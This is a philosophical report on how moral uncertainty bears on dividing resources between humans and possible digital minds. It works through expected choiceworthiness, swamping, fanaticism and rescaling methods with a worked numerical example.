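# When High-Stakes Moral Theories Outweigh Human Interests: Moral Uncertainty and the Division of Resources with Digital Minds

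## Dividing resources when unsure which moral theory is true

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is true. It differs from uncertainty about ordinary facts because a person can know exactly what each of her options would lead to and still not know which one she ought to choose. Catholic theologians debated how to act under moral uncertainty from the sixteenth century on, but modern philosophers took up the subject only recently. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) counted one earlier book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with it at length.

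Dividing resources between humans and digital minds is hard for anyone unsure which moral theory is true. A digital mind is a computer-based system with experiences or interests that matter morally. Suppose that such minds exist alongside humans, that both can benefit from the same limited energy, hardware and money, and that a government or other rule-maker must decide who gets what. On an impartial theory, equal welfare counts equally, whether it is human or digital. On total utilitarianism, the best-known theory of this kind, resources should go wherever they add most to total welfare. On a human-favouring theory, human interests take priority over equal or even greater digital interests. The decision-maker leans towards the human-favouring view but cannot rule out the impartial one.

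Nobody knows whether any digital mind exists yet. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls them "for now, largely hypothetical", while *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that there are good reasons to think some present AI systems have wellbeing. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that ignoring an AI that can suffer could cause suffering on an industrial scale, while protecting one that feels nothing would waste resources that could have helped beings that do feel. How much of this doubt is factual and how much is moral is a further question. For now, this section assumes that the digital minds are real and have welfare, leaving only the moral question open.

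The conflict can arise even if no one is a utilitarian. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a universal basic income, funded by taxes, for people who have lost their jobs to AI. They suppose that fast-multiplying digital minds have as strong a claim to it as humans do. If everyone gets an equal payment, the payment falls towards the cost of running a digital mind, which may be less than a human needs to live. If the state instead distributes the money according to how much good it does, most of it goes to the digital minds, because the amount that keeps a human alive for one more day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

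### Credence, choiceworthiness and stakes

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord introduce moral uncertainty with the example of Alice, who has £20. She could spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows these facts but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether buying the meal is morally permissible.

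Alice's *credence* in a moral theory is the probability she gives to its being true. Suppose she gives 80% to a common-sense view, on which she owes strangers little, and 20% to a demanding view, on which she owes them a great deal. (The bed nets come from the book, but the numbers in this paragraph are only illustrative.) *Choiceworthiness* is how strongly a theory favours an option, given as a number where the theory allows it. On the common-sense view, the meal is more choiceworthy than the nets by 1 unit. On the demanding view, the nets are more choiceworthy than the meal by 20. The *stakes* on a theory are the difference in choiceworthiness between the best and worst available options, so they are 1 on the common-sense view and 20 on the demanding view, which Alice finds less likely.

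A ratio like 20 to 1 can be estimated from common-sense judgments, as MacAskill and colleagues do for a larger gift. The charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a young child's life at about $3,200. Almost everyone agrees that a person in a rich country would do wrong to let a child drown in front of them to keep $3,200. MacAskill and colleagues find that keeping the money still seems wrong if giving it up would only remove a one-in-ten risk of drowning, but the intuition is less clear at one in a hundred. So if the demanding view is true, and a child far away matters as much as one drowning nearby, giving the money matters at least ten times as much as keeping it would matter if the view is false, though perhaps less than a hundred times as much.

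Not every moral theory supports this kind of arithmetic. Some theories only rank options, and some leave certain pairs unranked. We can speak of a theory's stakes only if it makes sense to ask how large one difference in value between options is relative to another. Comparing Alice's 20 with her 1 also requires an intertheoretic comparison, which is a judgement that a difference in value on one theory is larger or smaller than a difference on another. Philosophers dispute whether such judgements are meaningful.

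A person should give some credence to moral theories she rejects, because ethics is difficult, equally careful people disagree about it, and people are overconfident. In psychological experiments, subjects who claim to be 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time, and most experts do no better than laypeople. Nobody can test moral beliefs this way directly, so applying these results to ethics is an argument by analogy, but a fair one. Someone who thinks total utilitarianism is false could reasonably still give it a credence of 10%.

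The philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson hold that uncertainty about morality itself does not change what a person ought to do. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of Jane, a diner who would enjoy the foie gras and the vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she is not sure. If she picks the foie gras, she takes a moral risk for no gain, and it is hard to deny that she has made some kind of mistake, even if animals turn out not to matter.

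### Why the stakes could be extreme

The stakes differed by a factor of ten or more in the drowning-child comparison. With digital minds the factor could be vastly greater, because they may be much better than humans at turning resources into welfare. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" as an objection to utilitarianism. It gains so much more from every sacrifice than other people lose that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think this name could offend beings that might one day exist, so they use *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources.

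They distinguish this from a *super-patient*, a being with superhuman moral status, whose interests would count for more than a human's even if they were no stronger. Whether super-patients are possible is controversial, since some philosophers hold that humans already have full moral status and that nothing can exceed it. The case for extreme stakes does not require super-patients, only that a digital mind's welfare counts as much as a human's and takes far fewer resources to produce.

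Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds could come to have stronger claims to resources than humans do. The simplest is copying. Software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, and builders can keep adding hardware as long as its output pays for it, so a digital population could go through centuries' worth of human population growth in a fraction of a lifetime. Copying ensures that there is always another mind to benefit from the next unit of resources, even though it makes no single mind more efficient.

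Each of those copies is cheap to keep running, because a digital mind needs no food or housing and its hardware will probably come to cost much less than keeping a human body alive. Shulman and Bostrom give a hypothetical in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 times as much digital life as human life, even if digital life is no happier than ours.

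With enough hardware, a humanlike digital mind could also think thousands of times faster than a human, perhaps millions, because computer processors run millions of times faster than neurons fire. It could then live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Up to a point, running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, so it adds about as much extra life as a second copy would. But the extra life goes to an existing individual, who can keep turning wealth into more life at a nearly constant rate, which humans mostly cannot do. This matters on moral views that give weight only to beings who already exist, because on those views making more copies is no gain.

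The remaining routes depend more on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, designers could build minds without the boredom and tolerance that wear down human enjoyment, or minds capable of more intense pleasure than any human brain can produce. If welfare is getting what one wants, a digital mind could have wants stronger than any human's, or wants that take no resources to satisfy (Shulman and Bostrom suggest a preference that there be at least fourteen stars). Some theories count knowledge, friendship and achievement as good in themselves, and digital minds could have more of those too. The last route is size, since it would be something of a coincidence if minds of roughly human scale were the most efficient at producing welfare.

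Some of these routes are much shakier than others. For instance, there is no agreed way to tell whether one being's wants are a thousand times stronger than another's. But the argument needs only one route to work, and the route based on cheap copies relies on very little contested theory. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian should want all resources to go to them, and should let humanity perish if humans are no longer useful for anything else.

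The philosopher Bradford Saad's essay *Why digital minds could be a big deal* cites Toby Newberry's estimates of how many persons various regions of space could hold in the very long run. The estimates for the solar system are 10²⁷ biological persons or 10³⁰ digital ones, a thousand times as many. For the Milky Way they are 10³⁶ or 10⁴⁵, a billion times as many. The calculation assumes that digital persons would use energy as efficiently as a human brain does and that 1% of starlight would be available to run them. Saad warns against taking such speculative figures too seriously.

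### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people conducted in February and March 2025. Most respondents were digital minds researchers, AI specialists, philosophers and other academics, and seven were professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

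Caviola and Saad recruited largely through networks of people who already work on the subject, and they say their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are plausible or important. The responses give some support to this. The median for 2040 was about 50% among digital minds researchers and among AI specialists, compared with 15% among forecasters, though a group of seven forecasters is too small to be reliable.

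The respondents also assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and estimated how long after its creation the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds (their capacity to be benefited or harmed) would take to match that of a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. A minority expected much slower growth, and the average for a billion humans is 89 years even without those who answered "never".

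Respondents were far more sceptical about individual minds with enormous welfare capacity. Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a human. The most common answer was 0% and the median was 7.5%. Some respondents saw no commercial reason to build such minds, some doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, and some suspected that "1,000 times a human" has no clear meaning here.

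This scepticism weakens the case for extreme stakes less than it might seem to. The survey uses "super-beneficiary" for individuals of enormous capacity, but Shulman and Bostrom use it for beings that turn resources into wellbeing efficiently. A billion minds of ordinary human capacity would be enough if each needed few resources. A bigger problem for the case is that one respondent in five expected the welfare of digital minds to be negative on balance. If running more of them means more misery, an impartial theory provides no reason to give them resources for expansion, and considerable reason to prevent that expansion.

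### The standard case

From here on, this report compares methods of deciding using an invented numerical example, the *standard case*. Its numbers are not estimates.

A decision-maker divides a budget of 1, giving a share x to humans and the rest, 1 − x, to digital minds. The decision-maker has 10% credence in an impartial moral theory and 90% in one that favours humans.

On the impartial theory, a division is worth K(1 − x), measured in units of the value that the human-favouring theory assigns to giving everything to humans. K = 1,000 therefore means that the division matters a thousand times as much if the impartial theory is true as if the human-favouring theory is. K combines how efficient digital minds are with how the values of the two theories compare. The formula also assumes that digital lives are good.

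The formula accounts for the welfare that humans get from their share, which an impartial theory must also count. If digital minds are r times as efficient as humans, total welfare is x + r(1 − x), which equals 1 + (r − 1)(1 − x). The 1 is the same for every division, so only the multiple of (1 − x) affects how the theory ranks them.

The human-favouring theory comes in two versions. On the linear version, a division that gives humans a share x of resources is worth x, so each extra slice is as valuable as the last. On the satiable version, humans get nearly all the value they can from a small share of a very large total, and the division is worth x/(x + s), with s = 1/90,000. The constant s is the share at which humans have half the value they could ever get. With this s, a division with x = 0.0001 is worth 0.9, in line with a compromise Shulman and Bostrom propose in which humans keep 0.01%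 of everything.

| Human share x | Human-favouring, linear | Human-favouring, satiable | Impartial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | K |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.9999K |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.99K |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99998 | 0.5K |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99999 | 0 |

Both human-favouring versions rank the divisions in the same order, because on both a larger share for humans is always better. But moving from x = 1 to x = 0.01 loses almost all the value on the linear version and about a thousandth of it on the satiable one.

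Any method for deciding under moral uncertainty has to give a value for x in this case and determine whether x depends on K. If it does, then discovering that digital minds are cheaper to run than anyone thought would shrink the human share, even though nobody had become more confident that impartiality is correct. In discussing whether to create super-beneficiaries, Shulman and Bostrom note that one way of handling the uncertainty leads to spending all resources on them, even for someone who thinks this is unlikely to be the best use. They find it more plausible to set something aside for existing humans, even for someone who thinks it likely that spending everything on super-beneficiaries would be better.

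### Following the most probable theory

The simplest method, called "my favourite theory", is to pick the theory one finds most probable and do what it recommends. In the standard case it gives x = 1 for any K. It also requires no intertheoretic comparisons, which will appeal to anyone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless. MacAskill and colleagues raise two objections that most writers on the subject have to address.

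The first is that it ignores stakes. Suppose a person is 51% confident in a theory on which her choice is a minor matter and 49% confident in one on which the wrong choice would be grave. Under this method, she should follow the first theory, even if the wrong choice were a million times worse according to the second.

The other problem is that the answer depends on how she counts theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival, and therefore follows utilitarianism. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different forms and gives each 30%. The rival is now her favourite theory, so she follows it instead, even though both forms of utilitarianism recommend what she was already going to do. The same thing happens in the standard case if the 90% credence is spread over ten variants of the human-favouring theory at 9%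 each. The impartial theory becomes the favourite with its 10%, and humans get nothing instead of everything.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend a version of the method, propose counting two theories as one if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. One objection is that almost any two theories disagree in some case, so a real person's credence would still be split into tiny shares. Suppose Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The versions differ only in rare cases. If she must choose between a larger total benefit spread unequally and a slightly smaller one spread equally, the method requires the unequal one because utilitarianism is her favourite theory, even though she is 98% sure that this is wrong.

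One can fix the counting problem by choosing the option most likely to be right instead of the theory most likely to be true. Tracy then picks the equal distribution, and in the standard case x stays at 1 however finely one divides the 90%. But stakes still make no difference, and the rule leaves no room for compromise. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Susan, a doctor who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her three options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both, so she is certain it is not the right one, yet a conscientious doctor would clearly choose it. In the standard case, every division strictly between 0 and 1 is like Susan's third option, because it is best on neither theory. A rule based only on each theory's best option can therefore give humans all of the resources or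 none of them, but cannot divide them.

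## Weighing theories by credence and stakes

A rule that can divide resources has to use how much better one division is than another on each theory, as well as which division is best. The best-known rule of this kind is *maximizing expected choiceworthiness* (MEC). The decision-maker takes an option's choiceworthiness on each theory, multiplies it by her credence in that theory and adds up the results. She does this for every option and picks the one with the highest total. If she has credence p₁ in the first theory, p₂ in the second and so on, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on the first theory, then the expected choiceworthiness of A is

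p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(A)

Multiplying Alice's credences by the stakes gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the meal and 0.2 × 20 = 4 for the bed nets. Under MEC, she should buy the nets, even though she thinks the demanding view is unlikely.

MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC at length, and MacAskill and Ord's article *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) makes much of the same case. They defend it only for situations in which every theory assigns numerical choiceworthiness and a person can compare those numbers across theories. They propose other rules for other situations.

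### What the rule gets right

The case of Susan, the doctor who doubts whether chimpanzees matter morally, shows how MEC can favor a compromise. In MacAskill and Ord's numerical version, she has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would leave Anne alive with a welfare of 50, or cure Charlotte completely, for a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the vial, both survive with a welfare of 49 each. If chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, giving the vial to Anne is worth 50, giving it to Charlotte is worth 0, and splitting it is worth 49. If chimpanzee welfare counts fully, the values are 50, 100 and 98. Susan has equal credence in the two views, so the expected values are 50, 50 and 73.5, and MEC favors splitting the vial.

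MEC favours splitting the vial because this compromise is almost as good as the best option on each view. When a compromise is mediocre on each view, MEC usually favours one extreme or the other, which matters a great deal in the standard case.

The problem of counting theories also disappears. If ten variants of the human-favouring theory at 9% each all value a division at x, they contribute 10 × 0.09x = 0.9x, the same as the single theory did. If the variants differ slightly, the total shifts slightly. Dividing a variant further does not remove it from the sum.

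Picking the option most likely to be right has another defect, which MacAskill and Ord illustrate with a chooser called Ursula. She has almost equal credence in three theories and holds option A. She swaps A for B because B is better on two of the three theories, then swaps B for C and C for A′ for the same reason. But A′ is worse than A on all three theories, so she is certain that she has ended up with something worse than she started with. Someone who follows MEC avoids this, because she gives each option a single total and swaps only for a higher one.

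### Moral doubt and factual doubt

The main argument for MEC is an analogy with uncertainty about facts. When people are unsure about facts, the standard theory of rational choice has them weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability. MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. Nobody uses a special decision rule for uncertainty about biology, or for uncertainty about things that could not have been otherwise, so it would be arbitrary to make an exception for morality alone.

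They compare two cases. Julia is deciding whether to speed round a blind corner. Probably nobody is crossing, but if someone is, she will severely injure them. Slowing down would only make her a little late for work. Harry is deciding whether to eat meat. He thinks animals probably do not matter morally, but if they do, he would be committing a grave wrong. He would lose only some enjoyment by choosing the vegetarian meal. Both are weighing a small, certain sacrifice against an unlikely but serious wrong. Anyone who thinks Julia should slow down needs a reason not to give Harry the same advice.

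Sometimes a person cannot tell whether her doubt is empirical or moral. Sophie is certain that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether this is because she is unsure what chickens can experience or because she is unsure which capacities make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it might be worth a lot of effort for her to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre. Someone who doubts that an AI system matters morally may well be in Sophie's position.

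The main objection to averaging across moral theories is that moral truths, unlike facts about who is crossing the road, are necessary. If total utilitarianism is true, it could not have been false, so its real chance of being true is either 0 or 1, and there is nothing to average. MacAskill and colleagues reply with an example from mathematics. The thousandth digit of π could not have been different, but someone who has not worked it out should give a probability of one in ten to its being 7. She should therefore pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $10 if it is. If expected value is the right guide to that bet, the necessity of moral truths is no reason to reject it in ethics.

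MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to this reply. Standard probability theory gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so a theory that allows doubt about π has to depart from it, and they leave working out how for another time. The reply also does not address a difference between the two cases. The bet on π pays in dollars whatever the digit turns out to be, while in ethics the units may change from one theory to the next. The example shows that a person can have sensible probabilities for necessary truths, but not that the values on different moral theories can be added together.

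Brian Weatherson raises a different objection, based on self-interest. Bob could visit an art gallery on his way home without giving anything up. He knows that the art is beautiful and that he won't enjoy it, and he thinks it unlikely, though possible, that appreciating beauty is good for him in itself. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home, which suggests that people need not act on small doubts about value. MacAskill and Ord doubt that Bob gives up nothing by visiting, since he could be enjoying himself elsewhere. If he were choosing between two equally long walks home, one of them past great architecture, they think he plainly should take that one.

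The analogy does not settle how people should treat risk. Lara Buchak has argued that rational people may give extra weight to the worse possible outcomes instead of simply averaging. MacAskill and colleagues are open to this, but hold that whichever rule is right for factual doubt is also right for moral doubt. They use averaging because it is the standard rule.

### What MEC gives in the standard case

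Let p be the credence in the impartial theory, so that 1 − p is the credence in the human-favouring one. On the linear version, giving humans a share x has an expected choiceworthiness of

(1 − p)x + pK(1 − x) = pK + x[(1 − p) − pK]

The choice depends only on the sign of the part in square brackets. Humans should get everything if it is positive, because each extra slice for them then raises the total, and nothing if it is negative. It is negative when pK > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(K + 1).

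With K = 1,000, that threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The 10% credence in the standard case is about a hundred times higher, so humans get nothing. Giving everything to digital minds scores 100, and giving everything to humans scores 0.9. This is *swamping*, where one theory settles the decision because of its stakes even though its credence is low. It can happen with much smaller stakes. At 10% credence, humans get nothing once K exceeds 9.

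On the satiable version, the expected choiceworthiness is

(1 − p) × x/(x + s) + pK(1 − x)

As x grows, the first term rises, steeply at first and then more and more slowly, at a rate of (1 − p)s/(x + s)². The second term falls at the constant rate pK. The total is highest where the two rates are equal, which gives

(x + s)² = (1 − p)s/(pK), so x = √[(1 − p)s/(pK)] − s

In the standard case p = 0.1 and s = 1/90,000, so (1 − p)s/p is 1/10,000, and the formula simplifies to

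x = 1/(100√K) − 1/90,000

For K = 1,000, the human share is 0.000316 − 0.000011 = 0.000305, or about 0.03% of resources. Under the human-favouring theory, that share has a value of x/(x + s) = 0.000305/0.000316, about 96% of the maximum possible. The share reaches zero when 100√K = 90,000, or K = 810,000. For larger K, the formula would give a negative share, so humans get nothing.

| K | Human share, linear | Human share, satiable | Human-favouring value secured, satiable |
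|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.099% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.03% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.0089% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.0021% | 65% |
| 810,000 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The satiable version delays swamping but does not prevent it. As K goes from 1 to 10,000, humans lose 99% of their already small share but only about a tenth of the value. By K = 810,000, they have lost the rest. Credence matters less than one might expect. If the decision-maker raised her credence in the impartial theory from 10% to 50% at K = 1,000, humans would still get 89% of the value.

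These shares are tolerable only because the satiable version assumes a very large total. People could not live on 0.03% of a single year's tax revenue.

### How large populations raise the stakes

In the standard case K is given. Work in population ethics, the study of choices that affect how many people will exist and who they will be, shows one way K could become very large. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, consider someone who is unsure how to value populations of different sizes. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, past, present and future. On the average view, it is their average wellbeing. On person-affecting views, only certain people count, such as those who already exist, so creating a happy person adds nothing. Greaves and Ord assume that the agent maximizes expected value across these theories,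 as MEC requires. They find that as populations grow, her choices come to match the total view, however low her nonzero credence in it.

The simplest case is adding one person whose life is worth living but below average. Suppose the existing people have an average wellbeing of 50 and the new person would have 10. On the total view, adding them is an improvement of 10, whatever the size of the population. On the average view, it makes things worse, but by less as the population grows. With 99 existing people the average drops by 0.4, and with a billion it drops by 0.00000004. If the population is large enough, any fixed credence above zero in the total view makes adding the person the better choice.

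Greaves and Ord also estimate whether this would happen with realistic numbers. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century, and that the present generation could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gave up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing. On the total view, the reduction is worth 700 million of the 70 trillion expected future lives, while the sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million lives. The net gain is therefore 99 times the sacrifice. If the only rival is a person-affecting view, the agent should make the sacrifice so long as her credence in the total view is more than about 1% of her credence in that rival.

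The ratio of benefit to loss is far greater for settling other planets. Greaves and Ord imagine 100,000 settlements, each lasting 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. Creating them would lower the quality of life on Earth by 10% for a century. On the total view, the benefit is 100 million times what present people lose, so a credence of 1 in 100 million in that view would be enough to favor settlement.

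Greaves and Ord do not discuss digital minds, but the settlement calculation does not depend on whether the settlers are biological or digital. Toby Newberry speculatively estimates that the solar system could hold 10³⁰ digital persons, about 10²⁰ for every human now alive. If their lives were as good as ours, then by the same reasoning a credence in the total view of about one in 10²⁰ would be enough to favour creating them, even if everyone now alive lost their whole life as a result. An investment that only slightly raised the chance of such a population could still have an expected value greater than any resulting loss to people alive today.

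One weak point in this inference is that the ratios rest on the assumption that both theories put the same value on benefiting someone who already exists and differ only about people who do not exist yet. Greaves and Ord find that rescaling the theories to give them equal influence makes it much harder for the high-stakes theory to dominate, though it still does under some ways of rescaling.

Another weak point is the assumption about how good the lives would be. On a *critical-level* view, adding a person improves the world only if their wellbeing is above some positive level. The stakes on these views also keep growing with the population, so the total view cannot outweigh them through population size alone. Greaves and Ord show that dividing credence among several such views has the same effect as putting all of it in one view whose critical level is their average, weighted by credence.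 For instance, 40% in the total view, which has a critical level of zero, and 10% in a view with a level of α have the same effect as 50% in a view with a level of α/5. They think future people would probably be above the averaged level. This is less safe to assume of digital minds built as cheaply as possible. If their lives were only barely worth living, the same calculation would count heavily against creating them.

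The result also covers only which outcomes are better, so someone could accept it and still think it wrong to take resources from existing people because they have a right to them. Person-affecting views also don't always favour humans. The version that counts everyone who now exists includes digital minds that are already running and excludes only minds that haven't been created yet.

### Swamping in favour of humans

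MEC has no built-in preference for digital minds. Suppose the decision-maker finds a third theory slightly plausible, on which the loss of humanity's share is a million times worse than it is on the human-favouring theory. She might think, for example, that the human line has an irreplaceable value that nothing could make up for. She gives this theory 1% and reduces the human-favouring theory to 89%, leaving the impartial theory at 10%. With K = 1,000 and every theory linear, the expected choiceworthiness of giving humans a share x is

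0.89x + 0.01 × 1,000,000x + 0.1 × 1,000(1 − x) = 100 + 9,900.89x

The total now rises with x, so humans get everything and digital minds get nothing. The third theory, with 1% credence, has outweighed a theory with 10%. At K = 1,000, a credence of about one in ten thousand in the third theory would be enough to reverse the result. If its credence stayed at 1% and K rose above roughly 100,000, digital minds would get everything again.

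The reversal is complete only in the linear version. If the third theory is satiable in the same way as the human-favouring one, humans get about 3.3% of resources. This is over a hundred times their share without the third theory, but digital minds still keep nearly everything.

MacAskill and colleagues describe a similar reversal for meat-eating. Harry's decision looked simple because it seemed that no moral view could object to a vegetarian meal. But buying beef leads farmers to raise more cattle, which may have moderately happy lives, so on some views, including total utilitarianism, it could be wrong not to buy beef. A vegetarian diet might also cost more than eating whatever is cheapest, and an extra $1.53 a week over forty years comes to roughly the $3,200 that could save a child's life. Once Harry accounts for these views, whether he should eat meat depends on exactly how much credence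 he gives each one.

A result about digital minds that is calculated with two theories may therefore not hold when more theories are included. People who reject MEC because it always sacrifices humans misdescribe it, as do people who favor it because it protects digital minds. Its result will tend to depend on whichever theory combines the highest stakes with a credence that is not too small.

### What defenders say about fanaticism

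Critics call a rule *fanatical* if tiny probabilities of enormous value can determine what it recommends. In the usual illustration, Nick Bostrom's Pascal's Mugging, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you any finite amount of value you name in return. You do not believe him, but you are not certain that he is lying, so if you name a large enough amount, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that a moral theory can determine your choice in the same way if its stakes are vast in a given decision, or in nearly all decisions.

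Infinite stakes create an even worse problem for maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does mild harm. He is almost certain that utilitarianism is true, but he gives 1% credence to an absolutist theory on which lying is never permissible. If lying is infinitely wrong on that theory, it has an expected value of minus infinity, and MEC implies that Doug should let ten people die. But he should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save them is infinitely wrong, so not lying has an expected value of minus infinity too. MEC then gives no answer, for Doug or for anyone else.

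The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested that one might either accept such conclusions or have at most an infinitely small credence in theories of this kind. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. If one's credence is zero, no evidence could ever change one's mind, yet some evidence clearly should. For instance, if all of Doug's intellectual peers came to accept absolutism after long reflection, he ought to take it more seriously.

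They reply that fanaticism is a general problem with expected value. It also arises from factual doubt, since nobody can rule out that churchgoing leads to an infinitely good heaven or that future science will produce astronomical amounts of value. They think whatever solves the problem for factual doubt will probably solve it for moral doubt too. They add that MEC does not apply to some absolutist theories, which may only rank options without measuring how much worse one is than another. This doesn't help in the standard case, because total utilitarianism does measure those differences.

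Greaves and Ord argue that expected value reasoning fails in cases like Pascal's mugging but works for house insurance, which is worth buying even though the chance of ever claiming is well under 1%. Any repair should therefore affect only extremely low probabilities of extremely high stakes. They think their population cases are more like insurance, partly because an honest inquirer should probably give at least 1% credence to the total view or critical-level views like it. Their other reason is that the verdicts are not repugnant and at most overturn mild preferences, since few people object strongly to settling space.

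Dividing resources with digital minds passes the first of these tests, because a 10% credence in an impartial theory is nothing like belief in a mugger's secret powers. It fails the second, because a verdict that leaves humans with nothing overturns one of the strongest preferences people have. Greaves and Ord accept that a person may reasonably take results like theirs as a reason to reject the expected-value approach, though that person must then say what should replace it. They also show that excluding infinite stakes would not prevent such results, because finite stakes can produce them at credences many people have.

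The other part of the defence is to examine the low credences before relying on the sum. Greaves and Ord consider "hysterical" theories, which are ordinary theories with all the stakes multiplied by, say, a million. They think it reasonable to have very low credence in these theories, which would usually keep them from dominating the sum. The third theory in the last section could be one of them, and a credence of 1% may be far too high for it. MacAskill and colleagues similarly treat each scaled-up version of a theory as a separate theory that needs its own credence, so moral uncertainty creates more work for ethics instead of letting people skip its arguments.

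This is sound advice, but following it takes more precision than anyone has. Suppose the decision-maker thinks K is almost certainly 1, so that the stakes on both theories are equal. In the linear version, humans should then get everything. But if she also gives a credence of slightly under one in a million to K being a million, humans should get nothing. Hardly anyone could say whether their credence in that possibility is one in a million or one in ten million, yet the whole division depends on it.

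A simpler complaint is that MEC is too demanding if it can require people to give up everything. MacAskill and colleagues call this double-counting, because if an impartial theory is implausibly demanding, that is already a reason to have less credence in it, and MEC takes that lower credence into account. This seems right. But with K = 1,000 on the linear version, the objector would have to lower her credence from 10% to under 0.1% to avoid having to give up everything, and it is doubtful that demandingness could justify so large a drop for a view that many careful philosophers hold.

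Some people accept the fanatical conclusion. The blog post *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) argues that anyone unsure whether value has an upper limit should mostly act as if it has none. A large prize that exists only if value is unlimited seems better than a small one that exists only if value is limited. On the unlimited view, even a minute chance of infinite value beats the large prize, so by transitivity it also beats the small one. A commenter, Michael O'Connor, objects that this treats value as countable, like apples, whereas people judge how important something is without tallying it. The blogger also says he could not make the argument work between consequentialism and deontology, which he thinks value fundamentally different kinds of thing. Some human-favouring theories, such as those that rest on special duties to one's own kind, may differ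 from total utilitarianism in this way.

Baker doubts that the general reply succeeds. In decision theory, one proposed remedy for fanaticism is to cap a person's own utility function. Someone who is unsure about morality cannot use this remedy in the same way, because she has to leave open that an uncapped moral theory is true, and any credence in that theory brings the problem back. If Baker is right, even a complete solution to the mugger and lottery cases might leave MEC open to fanaticism, and its defenders would need a remedy designed for moral theories. One candidate is to rescale the theories before adding them up. Baker argues that this stops fanaticism only by making MEC insensitive to stakes, when its sensitivity to stakes was what made it attractive.

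## Giving each theory an equal say by rescaling its values

Rescaling, the remedy that Baker rejects, relies on the fact that a moral theory does not fix the unit its values are measured in. Multiplying all its values by a thousand changes neither its ranking of the options nor the relative sizes of the differences in value between them. But MEC needs a common unit, and the choice of unit can settle a decision in advance.

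MacAskill and colleagues use average and total utilitarianism to show how the choice of units can determine which theory prevails. Suppose a decision-maker chooses units so that the two theories agree about a world of one person. In a world of billions, the total view then has much higher stakes and determines nearly every choice about population. If she makes the theories agree about a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, the average view determines nearly every choice. MacAskill and colleagues think that when nothing else settles how two theories compare, theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what she does. They call this the principle of *equal say*.

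### Equal range and equal variance

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed giving theories an equal say by rescaling their values. In any decision, the best option on each theory gets one fixed value, and the worst gets another. The range of values, which this report calls the stakes, is then the same on all theories, so only credence and the position of the options in between can make a difference. Lockhart compared this to an election, in which every vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels.

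Andrew Sepielli objected that the choice of range is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalize the gap between the best option and the average one. The economist Amartya Sen had earlier raised a similar doubt about comparing people's preferences. In *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) argue that the best method is *variance normalization*, which gives every theory's values the same spread across the options.

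To apply it, the decision-maker first gives each option a weight m(A), with the weights adding up to 1. For each theory she finds the weighted average value μ of the options. The variance is the weighted average of the squared distances from μ, and its square root is the standard deviation σ. She then replaces each value with

CW*(A) = (CW(A) − μ) / σ

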